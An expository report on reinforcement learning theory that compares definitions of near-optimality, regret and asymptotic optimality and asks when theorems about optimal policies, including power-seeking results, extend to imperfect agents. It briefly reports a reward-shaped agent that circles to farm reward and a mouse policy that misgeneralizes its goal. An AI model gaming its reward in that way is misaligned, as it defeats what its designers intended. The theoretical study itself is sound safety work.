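# Exactly optimal and nearly optimal policies in the theory of reinforcement learning agents

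## Policies, values and the meanings of "nearly optimal"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that choose actions, receive numerical rewards and learn to collect more of them. Much of the theory consists of theorems about optimal policies, which are rules of behaviour that no other rule can beat on the given reward. Any real agent will fall short of the optimum, so it is an open question in each case what a theorem about optimal agents implies for it.

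The question matters because theorists use optimal policies as stand-ins for very capable machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls them a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents" and leaves the extension to learned policies for future work. Two other papers allow for suboptimal policies from the start. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) remarks that real agents are rarely optimal, especially on long tasks with many sub-goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies approximate optima because training has only finite optimization power. These two papers define "approximate" differently. At least seven definitions are in use, and an agent that is nearly optimal by one can perform very badly by another.

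### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use finitely many states and actions, which is enough for most of what follows.

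A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A deterministic policy always gives a single action, while a stochastic policy randomises. In the most general case, the action may depend on the whole history of states and actions so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it gives the same action (or the same probabilities) on every visit to that state. As explained below, this distinction determines whether a nearly optimal agent may stop trying after a few hundred steps.

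The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.35; with γ = 0.99 it counts as 0.90. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects from there:

V(π, s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the current step, r₁ that of the next, and so on. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

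Vmax(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. An optimal policy attains this value. An ε-optimal policy π comes within ε of it, so V(π, s) ≥ Vmax(s) − ε. Such a policy is informally called "nearly optimal" when ε is small. Regret is the general term for how much less value or reward a policy gets than an optimal one.

### The fork

This report uses one small example throughout. An agent at a fork can switch itself off or enter room A, B or C, and its choice is permanent. It receives no reward at the fork, then receives the reward of its chosen option on every later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of r per step has a value at the fork of 0.9r + 0.81r + 0.729r + … = 9r. The rewards are invented, and all figures for this example were calculated for this report.

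| Choice at the fork | Reward per step | Value | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.85 | 7.65 | 0 |
| Off | 0.80 | 7.20 | 0.45 |
| Room B | 0.30 | 2.70 | 4.95 |
| Room C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.75 |

The only optimal policy enters room A. A theorem about optimal policies would therefore correctly imply that an optimal agent with this reward function does not switch itself off. This conclusion fails for a 0.5-optimal agent, which may choose "off" every time because doing so loses only 0.45 in value. This loss is the action gap at the fork, which is the value lost by taking the second-best action once and acting optimally afterwards.

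With ε = 0.1, a deterministic policy has to enter A, but a stochastic policy may switch off with a probability of up to 22 per cent, because 0.22 × 0.45 is just under 0.1. It may instead enter room C about 1.5 per cent of the time for the same loss of value. A bound on value limits the product of how often the agent errs and how much value each error loses, so it permits either frequent small errors or rare large ones.

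The size of ε means little without the scale of the rewards. Grand-Clément points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which policies are optimal. Multiplication does change which policies are ε-optimal. If the four rewards at the fork were ten times as large, "off" would fall 4.5 short of the optimum, and a 0.5-optimal deterministic agent could no longer choose it. Rescaling the rewards therefore matters for a theorem with a fixed ε, though it does not affect theorems about exact optima.

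### From the start state or from every state

Papers define even plain ε-optimality in two ways, one stronger than the other. Grand-Clément calls a policy ε-optimal if its value from a given starting state (or distribution over starting states) is within ε of the best possible, and *uniformly* ε-optimal if this holds for every starting state. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) uses "ε-optimal" alone for the version that covers every state.

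A policy judged only by its value from the starting state can choose arbitrarily bad actions in states that the agent never reaches. Grand-Clément notes that this is true of exactly optimal policies too. For example, a chess player whose opening always avoids a certain position loses nothing by not knowing how to play it.

If the start state is random and every state has some chance of being the start, a policy that is optimal on average is also optimal from every state. A nearly optimal policy, however, can do much worse from some states than it does on average. If it loses at most ε on average, it may lose up to ε/p from a state that is the start with probability p (own calculation). For example, if ε is 0.1 and a state is the start once in a hundred times, the permitted loss from that state is 10, which is the maximum possible return when γ is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1.

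Discounting opens a wider gap still. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that γ = 0.99, so that the largest possible value is 100, and let ε = 1. One per cent of the maximum sounds like a strict standard. Everything that happens from step n onwards, however, is worth at most

0.99ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.99ⁿ⁺² + … = 100 × 0.99ⁿ

as seen from the start. This falls to 1 or less once 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which requires n ≥ ln 100 / (−ln 0.99) = 4.605 / 0.01005 ≈ 458.2. A policy that copies an optimal one for 459 steps can therefore do anything at all afterwards, for ever, and still be 1-optimal from the start state (own calculation). If a step lasts one second, the guarantee covers seven minutes and 39 seconds.

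Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call this stretch the effective horizon, defined as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining discount weights make up at most a chosen share η of the total. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, it is the same 459 steps. The agent can act freely after 688 steps if ε = 0.1 and after 917 if ε = 0.01, so reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 only doubles the time for which it has to act well (own calculations).

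ε-optimality from every state removes this freedom. After 459 steps the agent is in some state, and the policy's value from that state must again be within 1 of the best available there. The same goes for the step after. If the state still offers a value of 100 and the agent now does nothing and earns nothing, it falls short by 100 where the bound allows 1.

A policy that counts its own steps can act optimally for the first 459 and arbitrarily from then on. If the count starts at zero, the policy comes within 1 of the best value from any state. It therefore passes a test that covers every *starting* state, even though it has exactly the defect the test was meant to exclude. A stationary policy cannot do this, because it has no access to the count. For policies with memory, the requirement has to hold after every history, however long. From here on, "from every state" means this stronger requirement.

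A policy that must be within ε of optimal at every state can still keep making mistakes. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the agent may lose 0.01 on every step forever, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, or make a mistake worth half a point about every 69 steps (own calculations). A per-step bound is often more convenient. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies its bound at every state but to the average shortfall per time step, because ordinary values tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, and a fixed ε would become ever smaller relative to them. The every-state requirement also allows irreversible choices. The agent at the fork makes its only decision there, and if ε is 0.5 it may switch itself off for good.

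### On average over tasks or in the worst task

Designers commonly train an agent on a range of tasks and judge it by its average value over them. An agent can then be nearly optimal on average and still perform very badly on some tasks, if those tasks are rare.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this precise with the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse should find the cheese, which in training usually lies in the top-left corner, so a policy of running to that corner and ignoring the cheese does well in most training mazes. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy has an average return within ε of the best possible on the training mazes but pursues the corner with full competence in the mazes it meets later. Its loss in those later mazes depends on how often the cheese is outside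 the corner, and it can be large. They prove only that such a policy exists among the ε-optimal ones, not that training finds it.

The fork example shows the same result. Suppose the agent faces many forks, and in one out of a hundred it can see that the labels of rooms A and C have been swapped. An agent that always enters A loses 6.75 in each swapped fork and nothing in the others, so its average loss is 0.0675. It is therefore better than 0.1-optimal on average, even though it makes the worst available choice in every swapped fork.

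An average also depends on how the tasks are weighted, and somebody has to choose the weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis on agents in very general environments, shows that for any computable policy and any ε above zero, there is a weighting of environments under which the policy comes within ε of the best possible average. This holds even for the policy of doing nothing. Near-optimality on average is therefore a property of a policy and a weighting together, and it is uninformative if the weighting can be chosen freely.

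The alternative is to bound the loss in the worst task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a policy's expected regret in a task as how far its expected return falls short of the optimal policy's. They let an adversary choose the mix of tasks that makes this regret largest, and ask for a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. In their basic setting the agent can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum is therefore within ε of optimal in every maze, and so under every mix of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner does not meet this standard, because the adversary can choose mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

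A policy that meets this guarantee can still do badly in two ways. First, the guarantee covers only the mazes in the set, so the policy may fail in a kind of maze that nobody included. Second, regret within a task is an expectation over chance events. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is within 0.01 of the best in the worst maze may still lose the entire return in one run out of a hundred.

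### As a relative shortfall

When an agent either achieves its goal or fails, it is natural to measure its loss as a fraction of the best achievable probability of success. Richens and colleagues do this for agents that receive a goal as part of their input. Such an agent has relative shortfall δ if, for every goal up to some level of complexity, its probability of success from the initial state is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability.

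Relative and absolute bounds differ most for hard goals. If the best policy succeeds only 2 per cent of the time, every policy meets an absolute bound of ε = 0.1 on the shortfall in success probability, including one that never succeeds. A relative bound of δ = 0.1 requires a success rate of at least 1.8 per cent. For easy goals, the two bounds are nearly the same.

The definition does not constrain what the agent does in runs that fail. If an optimal agent always achieves a goal, an agent with δ = 0.1 may fail at it one time in ten, and giving up harmlessly and wrecking the environment count equally as failure. Performance is also measured only from the initial state, so once the agent has lost its chance of success, nothing it does can lower its score.

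A large δ also allows an agent to be indifferent between outcomes. For example, an agent might have a goal it can achieve by bringing about either of two outcomes, and toss a fair coin to decide which to attempt. It attempts the more promising one half the time, so its probability of success is always at least half the best achievable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses this agent to explain why its proof requires δ < 1/2. At δ = 1/2, it may be impossible to infer from the agent's choices on such goals which outcome was more likely.

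### As regret over a learning period

The definitions so far assess a fixed policy. A learning agent changes its policy, so theorists usually assess the whole learning process by adding up the agent's losses. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, consider an agent that acts in a series of episodes of equal length. The agent follows some policy in each episode, and its loss is the amount by which that policy's return falls short of the optimal return. Its regret after T episodes is the sum of the T losses. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per episode tends to zero.

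Regret is a sum, so it does not show how the losses were distributed. If an agent faces the fork afresh in each episode, switches off fifteen times and otherwise enters room A, its regret is 15 × 0.45 = 6.75. If it enters room C once and otherwise enters room A, its regret is also 6.75. Dann and colleagues give the example of choosing drug treatments, where one would like to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent mild side effects, but a bound on regret does not distinguish them.

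Low regret also doesn't mean that an agent ever stops making serious mistakes. Leike's thesis gives an example with two levers, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 1. An agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good one at all other times. In its first million steps it pulls the bad lever 20 times, for a regret of 20 out of a possible million (own calculation). It will keep making this worst possible choice forever, at longer and longer intervals.

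The sample complexity of exploration, a rival measure to regret, counts the time steps at which the agent's current policy is not ε-optimal from its current state. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) credits the measure to Kakade. An algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with high probability, this count stays below a bound that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Dann and colleagues count episodes instead of steps. A PAC algorithm must eventually stop making large mistakes, but it may fall short by ε/2 in every episode forever. Regret allows the reverse. Many PAC algorithms do keep making small mistakes, because they stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy.

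Dann and colleagues prove that, if the threshold ε is small enough, no algorithm can guarantee in every problem both that its expected regret grows more slowly than time and that it makes only finitely many mistakes, where a mistake is using a policy more than ε worse than optimal. In a problem with two levers, an agent that tries the apparently worse one only finitely often may have misjudged it, and if it has, its regret grows in proportion to time. An agent that keeps trying that lever makes infinitely many mistakes. Dann and colleagues propose bounding the number of mistakes at all thresholds simultaneously, with high probability. This forces the agent's policies to converge to optimal ones, apart from a small chance that the guarantee fails.

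### In the limit of infinite time

The last sense depends only on the agent's long-run performance. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study agents that start without knowing their environment. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its shortfall tends to zero over time, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall's average over time tends to zero. Kim and Lee relax the strong form by requiring only that the shortfall eventually stay at or below ε, apart from fluctuations that tend to zero.

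An agent's behavior over any finite period does not affect whether it meets these definitions. It can perform badly for its first million years and still qualify, so Leike's thesis describes such agents as free to be "arbitrarily lazy". The weak form also allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time the agent spends on them tends to zero.

The definitions also have a more serious gap, because they measure the shortfall only from the agent's current situation. At each moment, the shortfall is the difference between what the agent's policy will earn from there and what the best policy could earn. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into a "hell" state, with no reward and no way out, therefore counts as optimal from then on, since every policy is worth zero there.

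Regret, by contrast, penalizes an early mistake that the agent cannot undo, because it compares the agent with one that chose well from the beginning. Leike's thesis gives the simplest case, which goes back to Hutter. One of two actions leads to "hell" and the other to a "heaven" that pays 1 on every step, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. If it guesses wrong, its regret after m steps is m. Whatever rule the agent uses for its first move, there is an environment of this kind in which its expected regret grows in proportion to time. Regret can grow more slowly only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) calls this condition recoverability, meaning that an agent that switches to the optimal policy late can still obtain most of the value.

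## Why exact optima are easier to reason about and harder to reach

Several of the definitions in the previous section differ only when an agent falls short of the optimum. When the shortfall is zero, absolute and relative bounds agree, and a policy that loses nothing on average over a set of tasks loses nothing in any task with positive weight in that average. A theorist who assumes exact optimality therefore avoids many of the choices between definitions and usually gets a shorter proof. But real agents often cannot find an exact optimum, and some problems do not have one.

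### A test that works one state at a time

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Vmax(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × (expected Vmax of the next state)

A policy is optimal from every state if and only if every action it takes has the highest value available in that state, where an action's value is the value of taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. One can therefore check a policy state by state.

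This also makes it easy to prove that an optimal agent never takes a certain action, because it is enough to find an alternative that is better by any margin. Suppose that "off" at the fork gave a reward of 0.849999 per step instead of 0.80. Room A would be better by only 0.000009 in value, and every optimal agent would still enter it with certainty.

Near-optimality can't be checked one state at a time. Suppose an agent passes two forks in turn, and a wrong turn at either one lowers the value from the start by 0.08. A policy that is 0.1-optimal from the start may take the wrong turn at either fork but not both, because it would then lose 0.16. Whether a wrong turn at one fork is acceptable therefore depends on what the policy does everywhere else. Optimal actions, by contrast, can be chosen independently in each state. If two actions tie for best in one state and two tie in another, all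 four combinations are optimal.

### Changes to the reward that preserve the optimum

Whether a policy is optimal depends only on whether another policy does better, so many changes to the reward function leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. As the previous section showed, rescaling the rewards is one such change, but it can alter the set of ε-optimal policies.

Measuring the loss as a fraction of the optimal value solves this problem, but the fraction changes when the same amount is added to every reward. At the fork, "off" loses 0.45 out of 7.65, or 5.9 per cent. If every option's reward were 10 higher per step, both values would rise by 90 and the same loss would be 0.46 per cent. Dividing instead by the distance between the best and worst options gives 6.7 per cent in both cases. But adding a room with a reward of −10 per step would then reduce the figure for "off" to 0.46 per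 cent, although nothing about "off" has changed (own calculations). Each of these measures depends on a choice that has no bearing on which policy is optimal.

Designers often add rewards to guide a learner, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can lead it to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move gives a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back then give a total reward of 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal.

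Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along any path that begins in state s₀, the discounted extra rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

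because each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. The total depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and every gap between two policies stays exactly as it was.

Suppose a designer gives the "off" state a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Switching off at the fork then earns an immediate bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but each later step in the "off" state adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Discounted to the fork, these losses total 9 × −0.5 = −4.5 and cancel the bonus, so the value of switching off is still 7.20 (own calculation).

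Klassen points out that potential-based shaping preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* derive the same result. A theorem about ε-optimal policies therefore still holds after this kind of shaping, with the same ε. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, an added reward without this form can change the optimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

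Shaping can nevertheless change what a learner does in a limited time, which is why designers use it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates of action values, and that shifting the potential can increase this benefit. Two reward functions can thus produce the same gap in value between any two policies and still lead a learner to different policies if training stops early.

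### The same optimum with the other policies reversed

Shaping and rescaling preserve the optimum in every environment. If the environment is fixed, many more changes do so. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that leave a given task's optimal policies unchanged. Some of these transformations completely rearrange the policies below the optimum, as a second reward function for the fork shows:

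| Choice at the fork | Value under the first reward function | Value under the second |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| Off | 7.20 | 0.90 |
| Room B | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Room C | 0.90 | 7.20 |

The second function swaps the rewards of "off" and room C. (The theorems on power-seeking discussed later use swaps of this kind.) Room A is the only optimal choice under both functions, but they rank the other three options in opposite order. A deterministic 0.5-optimal agent may switch off under the first function but not under the second, where it may enter room C instead. Any conclusion that follows from the optimal policy alone holds for both functions, so it cannot distinguish an agent whose most likely error is to switch off from one whose most likely error is to enter C.

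### Problems with no optimal policy

Suppose an agent can stop at any step n and receive a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/n. Stopping at step 10 gives 0.9 and stopping at step 100 gives 0.99. The agent can always do better by stopping one step later, but it gets nothing if it never stops. Randomising does not help, since the expected reward would still be below 1. No optimal policy exists, but for any ε > 0, stopping at any step n ≥ 1/ε is ε-optimal.

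When a problem has no optimal policy, any claim about all of its optimal policies is vacuously true. If the agent must choose when to stop, for example, it is true both that every optimal agent stops on an even-numbered step and that every optimal agent stops on an odd-numbered one.

Discounting restores the optimum here. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward for stopping is largest at steps 10 and 11, which tie exactly (own calculation). More generally, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an optimal policy always exists if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the agent has finitely many actions and observations. Most of the theory in this report concerns such problems, so the difficulty is usually finding the optimum.

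### The cost of learning which action is best

Choosing between two slot machines illustrates why exact optima are hard to reach. Each pull pays 1 or 0. One machine pays 1 about half the time, and the other does so slightly more often. The gap is the difference between these two probabilities. To find the better machine, an agent can pull each one n times and choose the one that paid 1 more often. Random variation in the difference between the two observed rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the agent needs n on the order of 1/gap² to distinguish the gap from random variation.

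For a 2.5 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, the agent needs about 1.92/gap² pulls of each machine. That is about 190 pulls for a gap of 0.1, 19,000 for a gap of 0.01 and 1.9 million for a gap of 0.001 (own calculations, with a normal approximation). The agent doesn't know the gap in advance, so it doesn't know how many pulls it needs.

An agent that only has to come within ε of the better machine needs on the order of 1/ε² pulls, whatever the gap is. With ε = 0.1, it can stop after about 190 pulls of each machine. If the gap is larger than 0.1, those pulls are enough to find the better machine with high probability, and if the gap is smaller, either machine is close enough.

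The same contrast holds in MDPs, where the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state. In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved that in a finite MDP, their algorithm E³ ("explicit explore or exploit") halts, with high probability, with a policy that is within ε of optimal from the agent's current state. Its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε, the largest reward and the inverse of the permitted failure probability. The agent keeps a model of the states it has visited often enough to know well, and either follows a policy that earns a nearly optimal return within those states or heads for a state it doesn't know well.

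Later work found how many samples the task requires if a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number is on the order of

(number of states × number of actions) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that no method can do better in the worst case, and Li, Wei and colleagues showed in 2020 that a method can achieve this for every meaningful ε. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 400 million samples for ε = 1 and 40 billion for ε = 0.1 (own calculations, leaving out constants and logarithms). The requirement grows without limit as ε approaches zero. An agent outside a simulator has the further problem of getting to the states it wants to sample.

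### AIXI and exact ties

The problems so far allow only a limited range of environments. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical agent, to define optimal behaviour with almost no assumptions about the environment. AIXI starts with a list of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As it acts and observes, it shifts weight towards the environments that made its observations more probable. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting mixture. AIXI is exactly optimal for its initial beliefs, but no computer can run it.

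Leike and Hutter measured how far out of reach it is. A function is computable if a program always halts with the right answer. It is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Higher levels require a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever halts. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, since ordinary computers cannot approximate anything above it. They proved that the following levels are sufficient:

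| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, maximising expected reward | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Two levels above limit computable | One level above limit computable |

In every row, settling for ε-optimality lowers the level by one, because an exactly optimal agent has to deal with ties. It can only approximate the values of its actions, with increasing precision. If two values differ, a fine enough approximation shows which is larger. If they are equal, no approximation can confirm it, because a difference might still appear at the next decimal place. In the stopping problem above, algebra shows that steps 10 and 11 tie, but no general procedure detects every tie. An ε-optimal agent can stop calculating once the remaining error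 can lower the value it achieves by no more than ε.

The last row differs from the one above it for an unrelated reason. AIXI's original definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. This version therefore prefers a tiny reward followed by zero reward forever to a reward of 1 after which the world ends. Leike and Hutter replaced the definition with one that counts all expected rewards, which also made the agent easier to approximate.

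The table lists upper limits on difficulty. For the exact agents, Leike and Hutter proved that some environments are as hard as most of these limits allow. Their lower limits for AIXI are weaker, and several hold only for particular choices of the programming language that defines its initial beliefs. Exact AIXI is incomputable for every such choice. Allowing near-optimality makes it possible to approximate AIXI with a program that runs forever, but for some choices no program that finishes can compute even a 1/9-optimal version (on a scale where values lie between 0 and 1).

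Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate without making the agent harder to compute, so they consider the restriction to ε-optimal policies mild.

### Becoming optimal in the long run

A policy that is exactly optimal for an agent's initial beliefs may not perform well in the agent's actual environment. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it stops exploring too soon. It expects to lose more reward than it gains by exploring further, and it may be wrong about that forever.

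Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under any computable discounting rule, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments. Their proof uses two environments that the agent cannot tell apart. The version below sets γ to 0.99 and multiplies values by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1.

In the first environment, the action "up" always gives reward ½ and "down" always gives 0. The first 29 steps from any moment account for just over a quarter of the total discount weight (own calculation), so at the start of a run of 29 "downs" the agent's value is at most three quarters of ½, which is at least 0.125 below the optimum. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this shortfall to tend to zero, so there must be a step T after which the agent never plays "down" 29 times in a row.

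The second environment is identical to the first up to step T. After that, 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never unlocks it, so it receives the same rewards as in the first environment and behaves the same way. Its value is at most ½, whereas always playing "down" is worth at least 0.747, the share of the discount weight that remains after 29 steps. The shortfall stays above 0.24 forever (own calculation). To rule out the second environment, the agent would have to keep testing long runs of "down", which would make it suboptimal in the first.

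Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent departs from the policy, so an agent that follows it always gets 0 when it could have had 1. Under geometric discounting (a constant γ), a weakly asymptotically optimal policy does exist, but it is not computable. It acts as if the first environment in its list that fits its observations were the true one, and explores in random bursts that become rarer and longer. For some discounting rules that make the agent ever more far-sighted, no weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists.

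These impossibility results cover deterministic policies, but a randomised agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent called Inq that does so with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones. The only requirement is that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. For example, a randomising agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t. This probability tends to zero, so the expected loss from exploring shrinks, but it falls slowly enough that the agent still explores infinitely often. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and because its initial uncertainty is finite, its probability of exploring tends to zero.

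The difficulty also depends on how many environments the agent has to consider. For a finite class of deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step.

### Traps

All of these agents learn by trying things, and some mistakes, called traps, are irreversible. The "hell" state of the previous section is the extreme case. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Lattimore and Hutter point out that without this assumption, a trapped agent also counts as optimal under the guarantees of the standard PAC algorithms for MDPs. For example, Kearns and Singh's guarantee applies to the state in which the algorithm happens to halt.

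In an environment with traps, asymptotic optimality can be harmful. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for environments where no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. There, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, because anything it neglects might be better. So for any event, with probability 1, either the event eventually happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable chance of bringing it about.

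One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They argue that for a person or an autopilot, this would mean a huge loss of ordinary capacities, since many useful powers can also be used for self-destruction. Their alternative agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. This guarantee is more modest, because a mediocre mentor sets a low standard.

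Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, uses a similar idea to bound regret, which does penalise falling into a trap. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment, each a finite MDP. At every step it can act on its own or delegate the choice to an advisor. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes a catastrophic action, meaning one that loses a fixed share of the achievable value even as γ approaches 1. Entering "hell" is catastrophic, but wasting ten steps is not. The advisor must also have at least a fixed probability of choosing a nearly optimal action, though it may otherwise perform poorly.

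The agent periodically samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor could have taken the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If no action passes the check, it generally delegates and learns from what the advisor does. In the choice between "heaven" and "hell", for example, neither action is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The advisor enters "heaven", which reveals which hypothesis is true. The agent rarely needs to delegate, because each delegation is informative on average and the amount to learn is limited.

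Kosoy proves that regret, on a scale where the maximum value is 1, is at most on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4). This bound corresponds to total regret on the order of n^(3/4) over n steps. Leaving out constant factors, the average loss per step is 10 per cent over ten thousand steps and 1 per cent over a hundred million (own calculation). As γ approaches 1, the agent's performance comes arbitrarily close to that of an optimal policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment, including where the traps are.

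One proof discards states that the agent cannot reach from the start. This does not seem to exclude traps, because an agent can reach a trap from the start even if it cannot leave, though a commenter on Kosoy's post suspected that the step limits the result to ergodic environments. More seriously, Kosoy herself considers the requirement on the advisor unrealistic for humans. She also notes that it makes the theory unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid all of them.

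## When a conclusion about optimal policies carries over

If an agent can at best come close to the optimum, a theorem about optimal policies is useful only to the extent that its conclusion also holds for nearly optimal policies. Whether it does depends first on the conclusion's logical form.

Some theorems set an upper limit on what any policy can achieve. At the fork, for example, no policy has a value above 7.65. Such a limit applies whether or not the agent is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof likewise applies to all computable policies.

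Other theorems show that *some* optimal policy does X. This conclusion always carries over to ε-optimal policies, because every optimal policy is also ε-optimal. But we can infer little from it about any particular agent, since one 0.5-optimal policy enters room A and another switches the agent off.

Conclusions about *every* optimal policy, including negative ones such as "no optimal policy switches itself off", are difficult to carry over to nearly optimal policies. A larger ε admits more policies, and a single exception among them makes the conclusion false, so these conclusions need a further condition.

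### How much it costs to give up X

Let X be anything that a policy either does or doesn't do. Let W be the best value attainable from the starting state without doing X (or the limit that such values approach, if no policy attains it). Then define

G = Vmax − W

so that G is the value an agent must give up if it doesn't do X. Two facts follow.

- If ε is smaller than G, every ε-optimal policy does X. A policy that doesn't do X has a value of at most W = Vmax − G, which is less than Vmax − ε, so it isn't ε-optimal.
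- If ε is larger than G, some ε-optimal policy doesn't do X. In this case W is greater than Vmax − ε, so at least one policy that doesn't do X also has a value above Vmax − ε.

If ε equals G, the answer depends on whether any policy attains W.

For a deterministic agent at the fork, let X be "does not switch off". Then G is the action gap, 0.45, so every such agent that is 0.4-optimal stays on.

If the agent can randomise, the claim that it *never* switches off has a G of zero, because it could switch off with an arbitrarily small probability and lose almost nothing. The probability of switching off is still at most ε/0.45. With ε = 0.09, this bound is 0.2, so the weaker claim that the agent switches off at most one time in five has a G of 0.09.

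A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. If all the optimal ones do X, the best suboptimal one falls short by some positive amount, so every deterministic stationary policy within a small enough ε of optimal also does X. But a proof about exact optima usually doesn't show how small ε must be, because it works for any positive gap.

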